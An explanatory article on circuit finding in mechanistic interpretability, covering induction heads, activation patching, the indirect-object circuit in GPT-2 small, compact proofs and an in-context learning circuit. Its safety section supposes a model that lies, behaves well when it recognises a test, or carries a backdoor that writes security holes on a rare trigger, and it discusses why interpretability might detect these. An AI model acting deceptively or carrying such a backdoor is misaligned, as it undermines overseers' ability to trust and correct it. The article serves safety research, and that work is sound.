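# Circuit finding in neural networks: its aims, its demand for exhaustive explanations, and its limits

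## Circuits in a transformer and the basic tools for finding them

Circuit finding is a method for explaining what a neural network does in terms of its internal parts. It belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies the computations inside trained networks. Training produces these computations by adjusting millions or billions of numbers, called weights, until the outputs are good, and the resulting network usually works without anyone knowing how. To find a circuit, a researcher picks one behaviour and identifies the circuit responsible for it, which is a set of parts of the network and the connections between them. The researcher then says what each part computes and tests this explanation by interfering with the parts to see whether the behaviour changes as predicted.

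In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) compare finding circuits to reconstructing readable source code from a compiled program. They had safety in mind, because developers and users routinely discover abilities, some harmful, in models that are already years old. The aim has changed little since. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) describes it as understanding small pieces of a network separately, so that the explanations eventually add up to an account of the whole.

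### Neurons, features and superposition

Circuit research began with networks that process images. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) reported what they had learned from thousands of hours spent studying individual neurons, mostly in InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs. A neuron, the smallest unit of such a network, takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs and passes the result on if it is positive. They made three claims, which they called speculative: networks are built out of features, weights link features into circuits that people can study rigorously, and similar features and circuits turn up in different networks. They had only anecdotal evidence for the third claim.

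A feature, in this sense, is a direction in a layer's activity, a weighted combination of neurons that responds to some describable property of the input. Sometimes the combination is just one neuron. InceptionV1 has a neuron that detects cars, and its incoming weights make sense given what the earlier neurons detect. Window detectors excite it from the top of its field of view and wheel detectors from the bottom. The network also has a family of neurons that detect curves. Olah and colleagues set the weights of a curve detector by hand, following their explanation of how it works, and the result behaved much like the original.

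Many neurons respond to several unrelated features. One in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Olah and colleagues call such neurons polysemantic. They make circuits hard to trace, because a single weight between two neurons with five meanings each represents 25 possible connections.

They also proposed a reason for it. In the layer after the car detector, the network no longer has a clean car neuron and instead spreads the car feature over several neurons that mostly detect dogs. They named this superposition and suggested that it saves neurons. As long as cars and dogs seldom appear in the same place, later layers can still tell which is present. Many features can share neurons this way because a space with *n* dimensions has room for only *n* directions at right angles to one another, but for exponentially many that are nearly at right angles.

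Features stored in directions that are only nearly perpendicular interfere with one another. The review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* describes a toy model in which a small network must compress a list of features *x* into a shorter list *h* = *Wx* and then recover the original as ReLU(*W*ᵀ*h* + *b*), where ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. With five features and room for two numbers, the network stores more of the features as each becomes rarer, because rare features are seldom active at the same time and the ReLU can remove the small errors. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, thought it unclear whether large networks really use superposition or whether it is merely a useful assumption. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* divides up a network's weights instead of its activity, partly to assume less.

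### The transformer as a graph

Elhage and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, extended the programme to transformers, the architecture behind modern language models. A transformer receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. At each token position it keeps a vector, called the residual stream, which starts as a representation of the token. Each layer reads from the vector, computes something and adds the result back. After the last layer, a matrix converts the vector at the last position into a score, called a logit, for each possible next token.

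A transformer alternates two types of layer. An MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layer consists of ordinary neurons and works on one position at a time. An attention layer moves information between positions using several attention heads, which run in parallel and independently add their outputs to the residual stream.

Each layer adds to the stream without overwriting it, so the final vector is the sum of the components' contributions. Any component can also read what any earlier one wrote. A transformer therefore amounts to a graph. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026), the nodes are attention heads and MLP blocks, and an edge runs from one component to another that reads its output. A circuit is a sparse subgraph that recovers a large share of the model's performance on a task. Researchers can also draw a finer graph, with single neurons or features as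 nodes.

Attention heads repay a closer look, since each one performs two operations that can be studied apart. Write *x*ᵢ for the residual stream at position *i*. Leaving out a scaling constant, the head gives every earlier position *j*, and position *i* itself, a score:

score(*i*, *j*) = *x*ᵢᵀ *W*_QK *x*ⱼ

A function called softmax turns the scores into weights *A*ᵢⱼ that are positive and sum to one. The head then adds this to the stream at position *i*:

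output(*i*) = Σⱼ *A*ᵢⱼ *W*_OV *x*ⱼ

The first matrix, *W*_QK, combines a query from the position that receives information with a key from the position that supplies it. It determines where the head attends, and the path through it is called the QK circuit. The second matrix, *W*_OV, determines what the head copies from the attended position and how that affects the output, and the path through it is called the OV circuit.

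The split between the QK and OV circuits has visible effects on a model's predictions. Elhage and colleagues point out that in a model with a single attention layer, a head that makes both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" more likely must also make "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" more likely. This happens because the QK circuit depends only on "keep" and "in" (or "at"), while the OV circuit depends only on "keep" and the word to predict, so neither depends on all three words. Elhage and colleagues often found such errors in the weights.

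### A two-head circuit, worked through

The obvious next word after the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" is "Sally". To predict it, the model has to find the earlier "Aunt" and repeat the word that came after it. A fixed table of which words follow "Aunt" would not be enough, because many names can follow it. Elhage and colleagues found that small transformers do this with two attention heads in different layers.

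The head in the earlier layer is a previous-token head. Its QK circuit makes each position attend to the one before it, and its OV circuit copies the token there. At the first "Sally", the head adds a record that the preceding token was "Aunt". The residual stream at that position now holds *e*(Sally) + *P e*(Aunt), where *e* stands for a token's initial vector and *P* for the previous-token head's OV matrix.

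The head in the later layer is the induction head. At the second "Aunt", where the model must make its prediction, it forms a query from "Aunt" and compares it with the keys of all earlier positions. Its score for the first "Sally" contains this term:

*e*(Aunt)ᵀ *W*_QK *P e*(Aunt)

If the product *W*_QK *P* matches tokens with themselves, the term is large, and the head attends strongly to "Sally". The match depends on the record of the token before "Sally", not on the name itself. The induction head's OV circuit then copies "Sally", which raises the logit of that token.

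Elhage and colleagues call this arrangement K-composition because the first head's output enters the second head's key. One layer is not enough because the key at "Sally" would then contain nothing about the word before it, and a head could only copy tokens that tend to be plausible after "Aunt" in general.

Elhage and colleagues tested the account in two ways. First, they gave the model a sequence of random tokens repeated three times, so that knowing which words go together could not help. The induction heads still attended to the token that had followed the earlier occurrence. Then they examined the weights. If the account is right, the QK term should match tokens with themselves and the OV circuit should raise the logit of whatever token it reads. Both properties tend to give a matrix positive eigenvalues, and all the induction heads scored near the positive extreme on both measures.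 They concede that positive eigenvalues are good evidence of copying but not proof. Together with the random-token result, though, this evidence makes the account one of the better supported explanations in the field.

That explanation, though, covers a very small model with two attention layers and no MLP layers. In a standard transformer, the MLP layers hold about two thirds of the parameters, and Elhage and colleagues had made little progress in understanding them. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, looked for the same heads in 34 transformers of various sizes. Weights are much harder to analyse in larger models, so they defined an induction head by its behaviour on repeated random sequences. They argued that such heads account for most of a model's improvement at prediction as it reads further into a text. They rated the evidence for this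 as strong and causal in small attention-only models but only correlational in large ones.

### Ablation and activation patching

When researchers can't identify a circuit from the weights alone, they change the network's activity while it runs. The simplest method is ablation, which removes a component's contribution by replacing its activity with zero or with its average over many inputs. If this disrupts the behaviour being studied, the component mattered for that behaviour.

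Ablating a component does not reveal what it contributes to the model's answer. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give the example of a model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The model's activity also encodes that the text is English and that the sentence states a location, and removing a component that handles either of these could spoil the answer too. Activation patching is more selective because it replaces a component's activity with its activity on a second, carefully chosen prompt, such as "The Louvre is in". The two prompts differ only in the landmark, so a change in the answer points to components that deal with the landmark or with recalling where it is.

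The procedure takes three runs. The model processes the original prompt in the clean run and a version that lacks the information of interest in the corrupted run, and the researcher saves the activity from both. In the patched run, the model processes one of the prompts again, with the chosen component's activity copied in from the run on the other prompt. Researchers often measure the effect with the logit difference, the score of the right answer minus that of a wrong one.

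The direction of copying determines what the experiment tests. Suppose the corrupted prompt changes the first "Aunt" to "Uncle", so the text reads "Uncle Sally" and later "Aunt". In the idealised circuit, the induction head no longer finds a match. Noising copies the previous-token head's corrupted output at "Sally" into the clean run, which should destroy the prediction. It tests whether a component is necessary. Denoising copies the head's clean output into the corrupted run, which should restore the prediction of "Sally" because the record of "Aunt" is there again. It tests whether restoring the component is sufficient.

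The two tests agree here, but Heimersheim and Nanda stress that they often do not. If a behaviour needs both of two components, denoising one alone does not restore it, because the other is still corrupted, but noising either one disrupts it. If either component is enough, noising one changes nothing, but denoising either one restores the behaviour. Real transformers contain the second arrangement because they have backup heads, which are mostly inactive until another head fails and then perform much of its function. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a measurement by McGrath and colleagues in which the backup compensated for about 70% of the lost effect. An experimenter who knocks out only one head at a time will therefore underestimate the important ones.

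A patching result also holds only for the prompts used to produce it. Swapping Angela Merkel for Joe Biden in a sentence about who leads which country can locate components that distinguish the two people. It will miss any component that represents "political leader" or "the answer is a country", because those facts are the same in both prompts.

### The same circuit in a commercial model

In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) examined the Aunt Sally prompt in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial language model from Anthropic. They used separately trained networks to break the residual stream into features, then split each head's attention score into contributions from pairs of features, one on the query side and one on the key side.

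The model had the outline of the two-step circuit. One group of heads carried "Aunt" forward to the first "Sally", where it became a feature for "the last token was Aunt". Another group, at the second "Aunt", attended back to "Sally" and copied it. But the matching was looser than in the toy model. The first group attended from first names to titles such as "Aunt" or "Mr.", a narrower rule than "attend to the previous token". The second group matched partly on any name and partly on names of aunts and uncles. When the text contained "Aunt Mary Sue" and ended with "Aunt Mary", Kamath and colleagues found that a query for "Mary" matched a key for "token after Mary", which is the textbook mechanism. They also found a separate match on names of aunts and uncles.

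When researchers removed the feature for an aunt's or uncle's name from the keys at "Sally", the model stopped repeating the name and offered generic aunt names, which is direct causal evidence for the account. But they had to intervene on roughly 3 to 10% of the model's heads to get this effect. They suspected backup behaviour, and fewer than half as many heads sufficed once they froze the attention of all the others. A circuit that takes two heads in a toy model involves many heads in a production model, and those heads follow several overlapping rules.

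### The four steps of reverse engineering

Sharkey and colleagues divide the reverse engineering of a network into decomposition, description and validation. Description covers both what each part does and how the parts interact. These two tasks involve different tools, and separating them gives four steps.

Researchers decompose a network by choosing its units, which can be heads, neurons, features or something else. An essay in the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's online series on this research, likens these units to the variables of a computer program, which let a reader think about one piece of the program's state at a time. Researchers describe a unit by saying what makes it active and what it does to the output, and connect the units by establishing which feed which. Ordinary patching is not precise enough to find these connections, because a change to one component affects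 everything after it. Researchers instead use path patching, which lets the change reach only one chosen target. They validate the finished account by testing its predictions, either on unusual inputs like the random tokens or with formal tests of the circuit as a whole.

In practice, researchers repeat these steps, and papers tend to report only the last round. Sharkey and colleagues add that a person has to choose the task first, and that researchers have so far favoured tasks that are easy to define and study. When a prediction fails, the description of a component or the original choice of units may be wrong, and researchers can't tell which from the failed test alone.

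## Why a circuit explanation is meant to be exhaustive and precise

How much a circuit explanation can leave out depends on its purpose. Researchers want to understand how a network produces a behaviour, predict what it will do on new inputs, repair it when it misbehaves, and rule out harmful mechanisms that nobody has noticed. An exhaustive explanation can mean one that covers every part of the network used in one behaviour, every input, or every mechanism in the model.

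Understanding demands the least of an explanation. The two-step account of the Aunt Sally prompt shows how a model can repeat a name, even though many more heads take part in Claude 3.5 Haiku than in the toy model. Prediction needs an account that also holds for inputs nobody tried while working it out. Hendrycks and Hiscott, in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), describe a case where this failed. Researchers collected the sentences that most strongly activated one neuron in BERT, an early language model, and saw a convincing pattern. On a different dataset, the same neuron responded most to other kinds of sentence.

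To repair a faulty behaviour, an engineer has to know every part of the model that contributes to it. If the engineer disables only the heads in a known circuit, backup heads may take over and the fault may remain. The engineer also has to know what else the disabled heads do, or the repair will break something. To rule out a hidden mechanism, a researcher needs an account of every mechanism in the model, on every input.

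In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) conclude that no explanation is best for all purposes. A rough explanation may be enough to monitor or steer a model, but a guarantee about a critical system requires a much more detailed one. The demand for exhaustive explanations comes mainly from people who want that kind of guarantee.

### The safety argument

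*Interpretability Dreams* (Olah, 2023) gives "a model will never lie" as an example of a claim safety researchers would like to be able to make. Machine learning researchers usually measure average performance over some range of inputs, but a claim with "never" in it is about the worst case, including inputs unlike any in the tests.

Testing a model's behaviour can't establish that the model is honest. Testers can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs, and a model that recognises a test might behave well for that reason alone. An honest model and a deceptive one could therefore give the same answers on every test.

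If the two models' outputs match, the difference between them must be in their weights and internal activity, which is the reason for looking inside. This reasoning applies best to a single network. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that people mostly deal with whole systems, in which a model may use tools or work with other models, and that studying any one network may not reveal how the whole system behaves.

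A researcher can prove that a network contains a harmful mechanism by finding it. Proving that the network contains no harmful mechanism is much harder, because anything the explanation leaves out could be one.

Suppose a model has a backdoor, a behaviour that only a particular trigger sets off. One prompt in a million contains the trigger and makes the model write a security hole into a program. On the rest, the model writes sound code. A circuit explanation that covers ordinary code-writing but misses the backdoor would correctly predict the model's behaviour on 999,999 of every million prompts, scoring 99.9999%. Including the backdoor would raise the score by only 0.0001 percentage points, even though the backdoor is what matters for safety. A researcher probably wouldn't see even that difference, since a random sample of 10,000 prompts has only about a 1% chance of including the trigger.

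The problem may get worse as models grow. In *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, Bushnaq guesses that destroying 95% of the circuits in GPT-2, a small model from 2019, might change its outputs a good deal. Doing the same to the far larger GPT-4 might hardly change its outputs, because the remaining 5% could still be enough to get most of the common predictions roughly right. Nobody has measured this, but if it is true, an explanation with the same average score can leave out far more of the circuits in a large model than in a small one.

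### Checking every feature

Nobody can try every prompt, so Olah proposes going through the parts of the model instead. According to a 2023 article in the Transformer Circuits Thread, the space of possible internal states grows exponentially with the size of the model, so researchers can search it only if they can split it into components that make sense on their own. Features are meant to be those components. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) argues that a complete list of a model's features would let researchers make statements about all of them at once, which would be a significant step towards showing that certain kinds of circuit don't exist.

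This is the idea of enumerative safety, which *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) calls "an ambitious dream". The dream is to explain the model's computations understandably in terms of a complete list of its features, and so guarantee that it won't do dangerous things such as deceive. In the example above, the model needs some way of detecting the trigger. If that detector is a feature, it belongs on the list however rarely it is active, so someone reading the list would find it.

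A complete list of features is hard to get. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder, a separately trained network that rewrites a model's activity as a combination of a few features at a time. It learns the features from a sample of that activity, so it cannot learn the trigger's feature if the trigger never appears in the sample. It is also unclear whether a single correct list exists. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) calls an autoencoder identifiable if separate training runs on unlimited data always yield approximately the same features, apart from their order and sign. The paper describes three characteristics of current autoencoders that make it hard to establish whether they are identifiable.

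A complete list of features would not show how they connect to form circuits. A deceptive circuit might contain only harmless features, such as one for what the user believes and one for what is true, with a harmful connection between them. Both of those features have innocent uses, so finding the circuit would also require checking the connections, which far outnumber the features.

The features alone could number in the millions. Olah hopes they fall into families, such as one feature for each combination of a word and a language. A person could then understand the model the way they would understand a large database, by learning how it is organised rather than reading every entry. Other AI systems could do some of the labelling, but then people would have to trust the AI that does the auditing. Olah calls the whole idea speculative and thinks there is a significant chance it won't work.

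### Why vague labels are not enough

To check whether a feature is dangerous, a researcher has to know what it does, and a label can be correct without providing that knowledge. For example, a researcher might give the label "refusal feature" to a feature that is active whenever a model declines a harmful request. That feature might detect harmful subject matter, detect requests that the model was trained to reject, register that the model is about to refuse, or only produce the wording of an apology.

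These possibilities lead to different predictions. If the feature detects harmful subject matter, a history student's question about poison gas should activate it even though the model answers. If it produces the apology, the model should still refuse when the feature is switched off, but with different wording. The label "refusal feature" fits all of these possibilities, so it predicts very little.

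Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, define the precision of an explanation *E* as

Prec(*E*) = 𝔼[log P(*x* | *E*)]

Here *x* is an observation, P(*x* | *E*) is the probability that the explanation assigns to it, and the average is over the observations expected if the explanation is true. An explanation that leaves four outcomes equally likely has a precision of log₂(1/4), or −2 bits. An explanation that allows only one outcome has a precision of 0, the maximum. Accuracy is the probability that the explanation gave to what actually happened, so a precise explanation can be badly wrong. An experiment can expose such an error, but almost any result is consistent with a vague label.

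Vague labels are also easy to patch. When the feature turns out to be inactive in short stories, the researcher can change the label to "refusal, except in fiction". Ayonrinde and Jaburi want explanations to be hard to vary, an idea they take from the physicist David Deutsch. They score an explanation by the logarithm of its accuracy minus its complexity, and consider it hard to vary if no small edit raises the score. They doubt that sparse autoencoders reliably meet this standard, because some features have so little effect on the model's output that they act as free parameters.

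Precision helps to rank explanations, but Ayonrinde and Jaburi also set four conditions for an explanation to count as mechanistic at all. It must be about the network itself and not the software around it, refer to things that exist in the network, make predictions that could turn out false, and trace a continuous causal chain from input to output "without any unexplained gaps". They call an explanation faithful only if its intermediate steps match the model's activity at each layer, since two different algorithms can produce the same outputs.

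The condition about gaps requires exhaustiveness in only one of the three senses, because it concerns the parts used in the behaviour under study. An explanation can meet all four conditions and still leave the rest of the model unexplained.

### Explanations that yield a proof

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, devised the strictest test so far of whether an explanation has gaps. They use the explanation to prove a lower bound on the model's accuracy. Ordinary ablation gives the unexplained parts of the network neutral values, but Gross and colleagues assume the values that would hurt performance most. They therefore count an answer as correct only if nothing in the unexplained parts could make it wrong.

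They tried this on a very simple task, in which a transformer with one attention head and no MLP layers reads four whole numbers between 0 and 63 and has to output the largest. They trained 151 such models, which were right 99.92% of the time on average. The explanation is short. The QK circuit makes the head attend more to larger numbers, with each number getting about 3.4 times as much attention as the number just below it, and the OV circuit copies whatever the head attends to.

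Each proof consists of a program that calculates *b* from the model's weights and a mathematical argument that *b* can never exceed the true accuracy. The proof's length is roughly the amount of calculation it requires. Without any explanation, one can still prove the exact accuracy by running the model on all 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) inputs. A good explanation should make most of that work unnecessary.

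| Proof | What it uses | Operations | Accuracy proved (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | Nothing about the model's insides | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% |
| Cubic | The separation into QK, OV and direct paths | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Best sub-cubic | The whole explanation | 2²¹ | 70.2% |

The cubic proof saves a factor of about four million because, in a model this simple, correct answers on certain inputs with at most three different numbers guarantee a correct answer on inputs that mix them. The sub-cubic proofs also replace parts of the model with the simple pattern in the explanation. They are shorter still but give much weaker bounds, because the real weights don't follow the pattern exactly and the proof must allow for the worst case in the difference. When a model's QK circuit was closer to the simple pattern, proofs of the same length tended to give better bounds, so the bound is some measure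 of how well the explanation fits.

Small errors were the main obstacle. The QK circuit is a product of several matrices, and the simple pattern approximates that product well. But if a proof approximates each matrix separately and assumes that the errors combine in the worst possible way, the estimated error is orders of magnitude too large, and the proof guarantees nothing useful. Gross and colleagues suspect that in many networks there is no short, understandable reason why such errors don't build up.

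Even a good bound on accuracy would not rule out a backdoor like the one in the example. With a bound of 95.3%, the model could still be wrong on nearly 800,000 of the 16.8 million inputs. To exclude a one-in-a-million trigger, the bound would have to be above 99.9999%. The method works for any property that someone can define formally, not just accuracy, but Olah thought it very unclear how to formalise a "deliberate" failure.

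Later work has studied networks with neurons. In *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) examined an MLP layer in models that do clock arithmetic. They found that the neurons together approximate an integral, and used this to compute a bound on the model's error in time proportional to the number of parameters.

*Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2025) used proofs to settle a disagreement between two earlier teams over how one kind of network works. The network learns to combine two rearrangements of a set of objects into one. Wu and colleagues could not get a useful bound from either team's explanation. One left the neurons' nonlinear step as a black box. The other described which inputs each neuron treats alike but not how the neurons work together, and it gave a bound of 0% for all 100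 networks they trained on rearrangements of five objects.

Wu and colleagues' own explanation filled in the missing steps. It guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of the 100 networks, in about a third of the time brute force took. It guaranteed nothing for roughly half of the networks, and when Wu and colleagues examined these, they found that many departed from the explanation in ways they could identify. Interventions had been less revealing. When they repeated one earlier team's causal tests on a network that they knew the team's explanation could not fit, the results still supported that explanation.

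Wu and colleagues acknowledge that a failed proof is weaker evidence than a successful one, because the worst-case assumptions may have been harsher than necessary. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call compact proofs a gold standard, but all of these networks are tiny, and in 2025 nobody knew how to get informative bounds for much larger models. Gross and colleagues suggest estimating what the unexplained parts typically do instead of assuming the worst. That might scale better but would give up the guarantee.

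### Whether a large model can have a complete explanation

Hendrycks and Hiscott think the goal itself is probably mistaken. Large models are complex systems, like the weather, and meteorologists don't forecast by following every molecule. A leading model's weights fill terabytes, while a person can hold perhaps a paragraph in mind. They argue that if a paragraph could capture what the model does, a far smaller model could probably have done the same job. A short explanation would also leave out the unusual cases that no simple rule covers, which are often the dangerous ones. They would rather start from patterns of activity across many neurons, which researchers can find and alter without knowing the underlying mechanism.

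One reply is that an explanation doesn't have to fit in a paragraph. Programmers understand large programs by working at a high level and checking the details only when they need to, and Olah expects that people can understand neural networks the same way. He also warns that researchers who start from high-level patterns easily find evidence for whatever they expect. For example, a simple classifier can seem to reveal a "dog head detector" in a layer that detects only snouts, fur and eyes, because these together predict a dog's head very well.

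Ayonrinde and Jaburi give a more theoretical reply. A network that does well on new data must have learned regularities in its training data, and a regularity is by definition something that allows a shorter description. This argument shows that there is some structure to find, but not that its description is short enough for a person to understand, or that the dangerous behaviour belongs to the regular part. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that models may also memorise answers or rely on collections of crude rules. They call the belief that people can understand everything important in such a model "Explanatory Optimism", and offer it as a conjecture without arguing for it.

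The compact proofs partly support the objection. Even in a model that does little more than find the largest of four numbers, the shortest useful explanation lost almost 30 percentage points of provable accuracy. But the objection applies mostly to explaining every mechanism in a large model, and a thorough account of one behaviour could still be feasible.

Leo Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI, defends the larger goal in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). He compares partial methods to finding a bug by printing out a few values at a time, which gives a fragmentary and sometimes misleading picture. Full understanding would be like using a debugger, which quickly shows programmers assumptions they hadn't realised were wrong. He thinks this matters most when outward behaviour can't distinguish between hypotheses, as when a model may be scheming. He also expects future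 systems to differ greatly from today's, and argues that people who know why a safety method works are more likely to notice when it is about to fail.

Gao concedes that full understanding may be impossible. A commenter on the essay called it unattainable, even if the aim is only to answer one question at a time, because being certain of any answer would still require showing that no hidden structure elsewhere in the model invalidates it. The commenter added that backup behaviour makes it hard in practice to show this even with less certainty.

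Gao responds to such doubts by arguing that the field can measure its progress without a watertight definition of full understanding. He says there is plenty of room to improve, because every existing technique scores exactly zero on the strongest tests researchers can devise, so for now they have to use weaker ones.

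## Two circuits tested for completeness

Compact proofs have so far covered only tiny networks, so researchers test circuits in real language models by ablation, removing everything outside the circuit and checking whether the circuit still performs the task. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) showed that a circuit can pass this test and still leave out important parts. They added two stricter tests and tried all three on a circuit they had found in GPT-2 small, a language model with 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads.

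### The indirect-object circuit

The model has to finish sentences like "After Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object. Wang and colleagues generated these sentences from 15 templates by filling in random names, places and objects. GPT-2 small gives the right name a higher logit than the other name 99.3% of the time, and the average difference is 3.56.

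One simple way to solve the task is to list the names, discard any that occurs twice, and output the one that remains. Wang and colleagues found 26 attention heads that carry out roughly this procedure. They worked backwards from the output, using path patching to find the heads that directly affect it, then the heads that affect those, and so on. They took the replacement activity from sentences with the same grammar but three unrelated names, so no name was repeated.

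| Class of head | Number | Function in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2 | Record, at the word after the first "John", that "John" came before it |
| Induction | 4 | Match the second "John" with that record |
| Duplicate-token | 3 | Attend from the second "John" to the first |
| S-inhibition | 4 | Make the name movers attend less to "John" |
| Name mover | 3 | Attend to "Mary" from the last position and copy it to the output |
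| Negative name mover | 2 | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover | 8 | Take over when the name movers are disabled |

Wang and colleagues also tested what the heads in most of these classes do. To check that name movers copy names, they multiplied the vector for a name by each head's OV matrix and looked at which tokens the result favoured. The name was among the top five more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

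The S-inhibition heads could steer the name movers away from "John" by passing on either the name or its position. To separate the two, Wang and colleagues patched in these heads' activity from sentences with different names or with the names in a different order. The resulting logit difference was close to

2.31 *S*_pos + 0.99 *S*_tok

Here *S*_pos is 1 if the position information is correct and −1 if it is reversed. *S*_tok is defined the same way for the name information, except that it is 0 for an unrelated name. Position therefore matters more than twice as much as the name. When both were reversed, the measured logit difference was −3.16, so "John" scored above "Mary" by almost as much as it had scored below "Mary" before. The induction heads supply part of this position information, whereas in the Aunt Sally example they do copying.

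Wang and colleagues also used the circuit to find a way to make the model err. If the model finds the answer by discarding repeated names, a second mention of Mary should make it more likely to choose the wrong name. They added sentences such as "Mary had a good day", and the model then preferred the wrong name in 23.4% of cases, up from 0.7%. An extra mention of John had no such effect. They acknowledge that someone could have thought of this trick without knowing the circuit.

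### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Let *F*(*X*) be the average logit difference when researchers ablate every head outside the set *X*. *M* is the whole model, *C* is the circuit, and *C*∖*K* is the circuit without the heads in the set *K*.

A circuit is faithful if |*F*(*M*) − *F*(*C*)| is small. For the 26-head circuit, the difference was 0.46, or 13% of the model's score of 3.56, so the circuit recovers 87% of the model's performance.

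Faithfulness alone is not enough. If a model contains two separate circuits for the same task and either one is sufficient, an explanation that covers only one would be perfectly faithful but incomplete. Something similar happens in GPT-2 small, where Wang and colleagues knocked out all three name movers and the logit difference fell by only 5%, because the backup heads took over.

A circuit is complete if |*F*(*C*∖*K*) − *F*(*M*∖*K*)| is small for every subset *K* of *C*. This means the circuit and the model must still perform similarly after the same parts are removed from both. In the example with two circuits, if *K* is the whole circuit that the researcher found, removing it leaves nothing of that circuit, while the model still performs the task using the other one.

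The 26 heads have about 67 million subsets, too many to check them all. Wang and colleagues tried random subsets and whole classes of heads, and the mismatch was always small. They then chose heads one at a time to make the mismatch as large as possible, and it reached 3.09, which is 87% of the model's original logit difference. The 26 heads are therefore not the full mechanism. The sets found by this search mixed several classes of heads, so they didn't show what was missing. One contained two name movers, two induction heads and a previous-token head.

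Wang and colleagues compared their circuit with a simpler one that had half as many heads and no backup or negative name movers. The simpler circuit's faithfulness gap was only 0.1, so it would have looked better on faithfulness alone. Knocking out random sets or whole classes of heads showed that it was less complete, but both circuits did about equally badly under the targeted search.

Minimality tests for the opposite mistake, including parts that the model doesn't need. A circuit is minimal if, for every part *v*, there is some set *K* for which |*F*(*C*∖(*K* ∪ {*v*})) − *F*(*C*∖*K*)| is large. The definition includes *K* because a head may matter only after others are removed. For example, after one previous-token head was removed, removing the other lowered the logit difference from 2.28 to 1.31.

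All 26 heads passed, but the standard was low. Wang and colleagues accepted any effect of at least 1% of the model's logit difference, and for the two weakest backup heads the change was only from 0.45 to 0.41. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) applies statistical tests to six published circuits. It reports that a circuit for completing Python documentation passes its minimality test, but that two circuits could lose 20% of their edges with little effect on how well they approximate the model.

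These results don't cover the MLP layers of GPT-2 small, which Wang and colleagues left intact in these tests. Knocking out any single MLP layer after the first did little harm, but knocking out all the layers after the first together reduced the logit difference to −1.1. The circuit explains how attention heads move information about names between positions, but not what the MLP layers contribute.

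### A circuit for in-context learning

*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) studied a more general ability in models about 30 times larger. In-context learning is a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt, without any change to its weights. Each example in the paper's prompts is a line with a short sentence, an arrow and an arbitrary label. Complaints might be labeled "bar" and pleasant remarks "foo". The last line has a new sentence for the model to label.

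They examined three models with three to four billion parameters: Qwen3-4B, SmolLM3-3B and Llama-3.2-3B. They measured performance by the margin, which is the log-probability of the right label minus that of the other label, in nats. A margin of 2 nats means that the model gives the right label about seven times the probability of the other.

The model stores a memory at each label token, whose residual stream holds the label itself as a value and the class of the preceding sentence as a key. About twenty heads in the middle layers write the keys. In two experiments on Qwen, Gao and Gao separated keys from values by patching the inputs to the eight most selective heads that read the memory. When they exchanged "foo" and "bar" throughout the prompt, patching the values moved the margin by 2.16 nats towards the new answer, while patching the keys moved it slightly the other way. When they changed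 the class of one sentence and kept its label, only patching the keys had the effect. Replacing the sentence with another of the same class hardly changed the answer, so the effect came from the change of class.

About ninety heads in the upper layers, called readers, compare the class of the new sentence with the stored keys and copy the labels whose keys match. A reader works much like an induction head, except that it matches a class of sentence instead of a particular token.

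The model also needs a way to leave the memory alone, since most text contains no labelled examples. A reader's attention weights must sum to one, so it has to attend to something, and when it isn't reading labels it attends mostly to the first token of the prompt. Researchers call such a position an attention sink. Gao and Gao give the share of a reader's attention that goes to matching labels as

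*m* = *n* *e*^*L* / (*n* *e*^*L* + (*N* − *n*) + *r* + *e*^*S*)

where *N* is the number of labels in the prompt, *n* the number with a matching key, *L* the head's score for a matching label and *S* its score for the sink. Labels that don't match score zero, and *r* covers the rest of the prompt. Suppose that two of four labels match, *L* is 2 and *r* is negligible. Lowering *S* from 4 to 1 then raises *m* from 21% to 76%.

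The gate is a direction in the residual stream that lowers *S* in this way. Heads in the early layers detect whether any label in the prompt has occurred twice, and the gate depends on this. When Gao and Gao added this direction to prompts without repeated labels, the sink's score in three of Qwen's readers fell by 1.75 to 3.65 relative to the score of a matching label. Adding random directions had little effect.

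Disabling the heads that detect repeats removed only about half of the gate's signal, and Gao and Gao don't know where the other half comes from. They could trace only a quarter to a third of the gate's effect on the answer through the twenty readers they tested. The formula fitted 127 of 140 heads in Qwen on prompts with twelve examples, but with eighteen examples it overestimated the attention to matching labels for more than 90% of heads.

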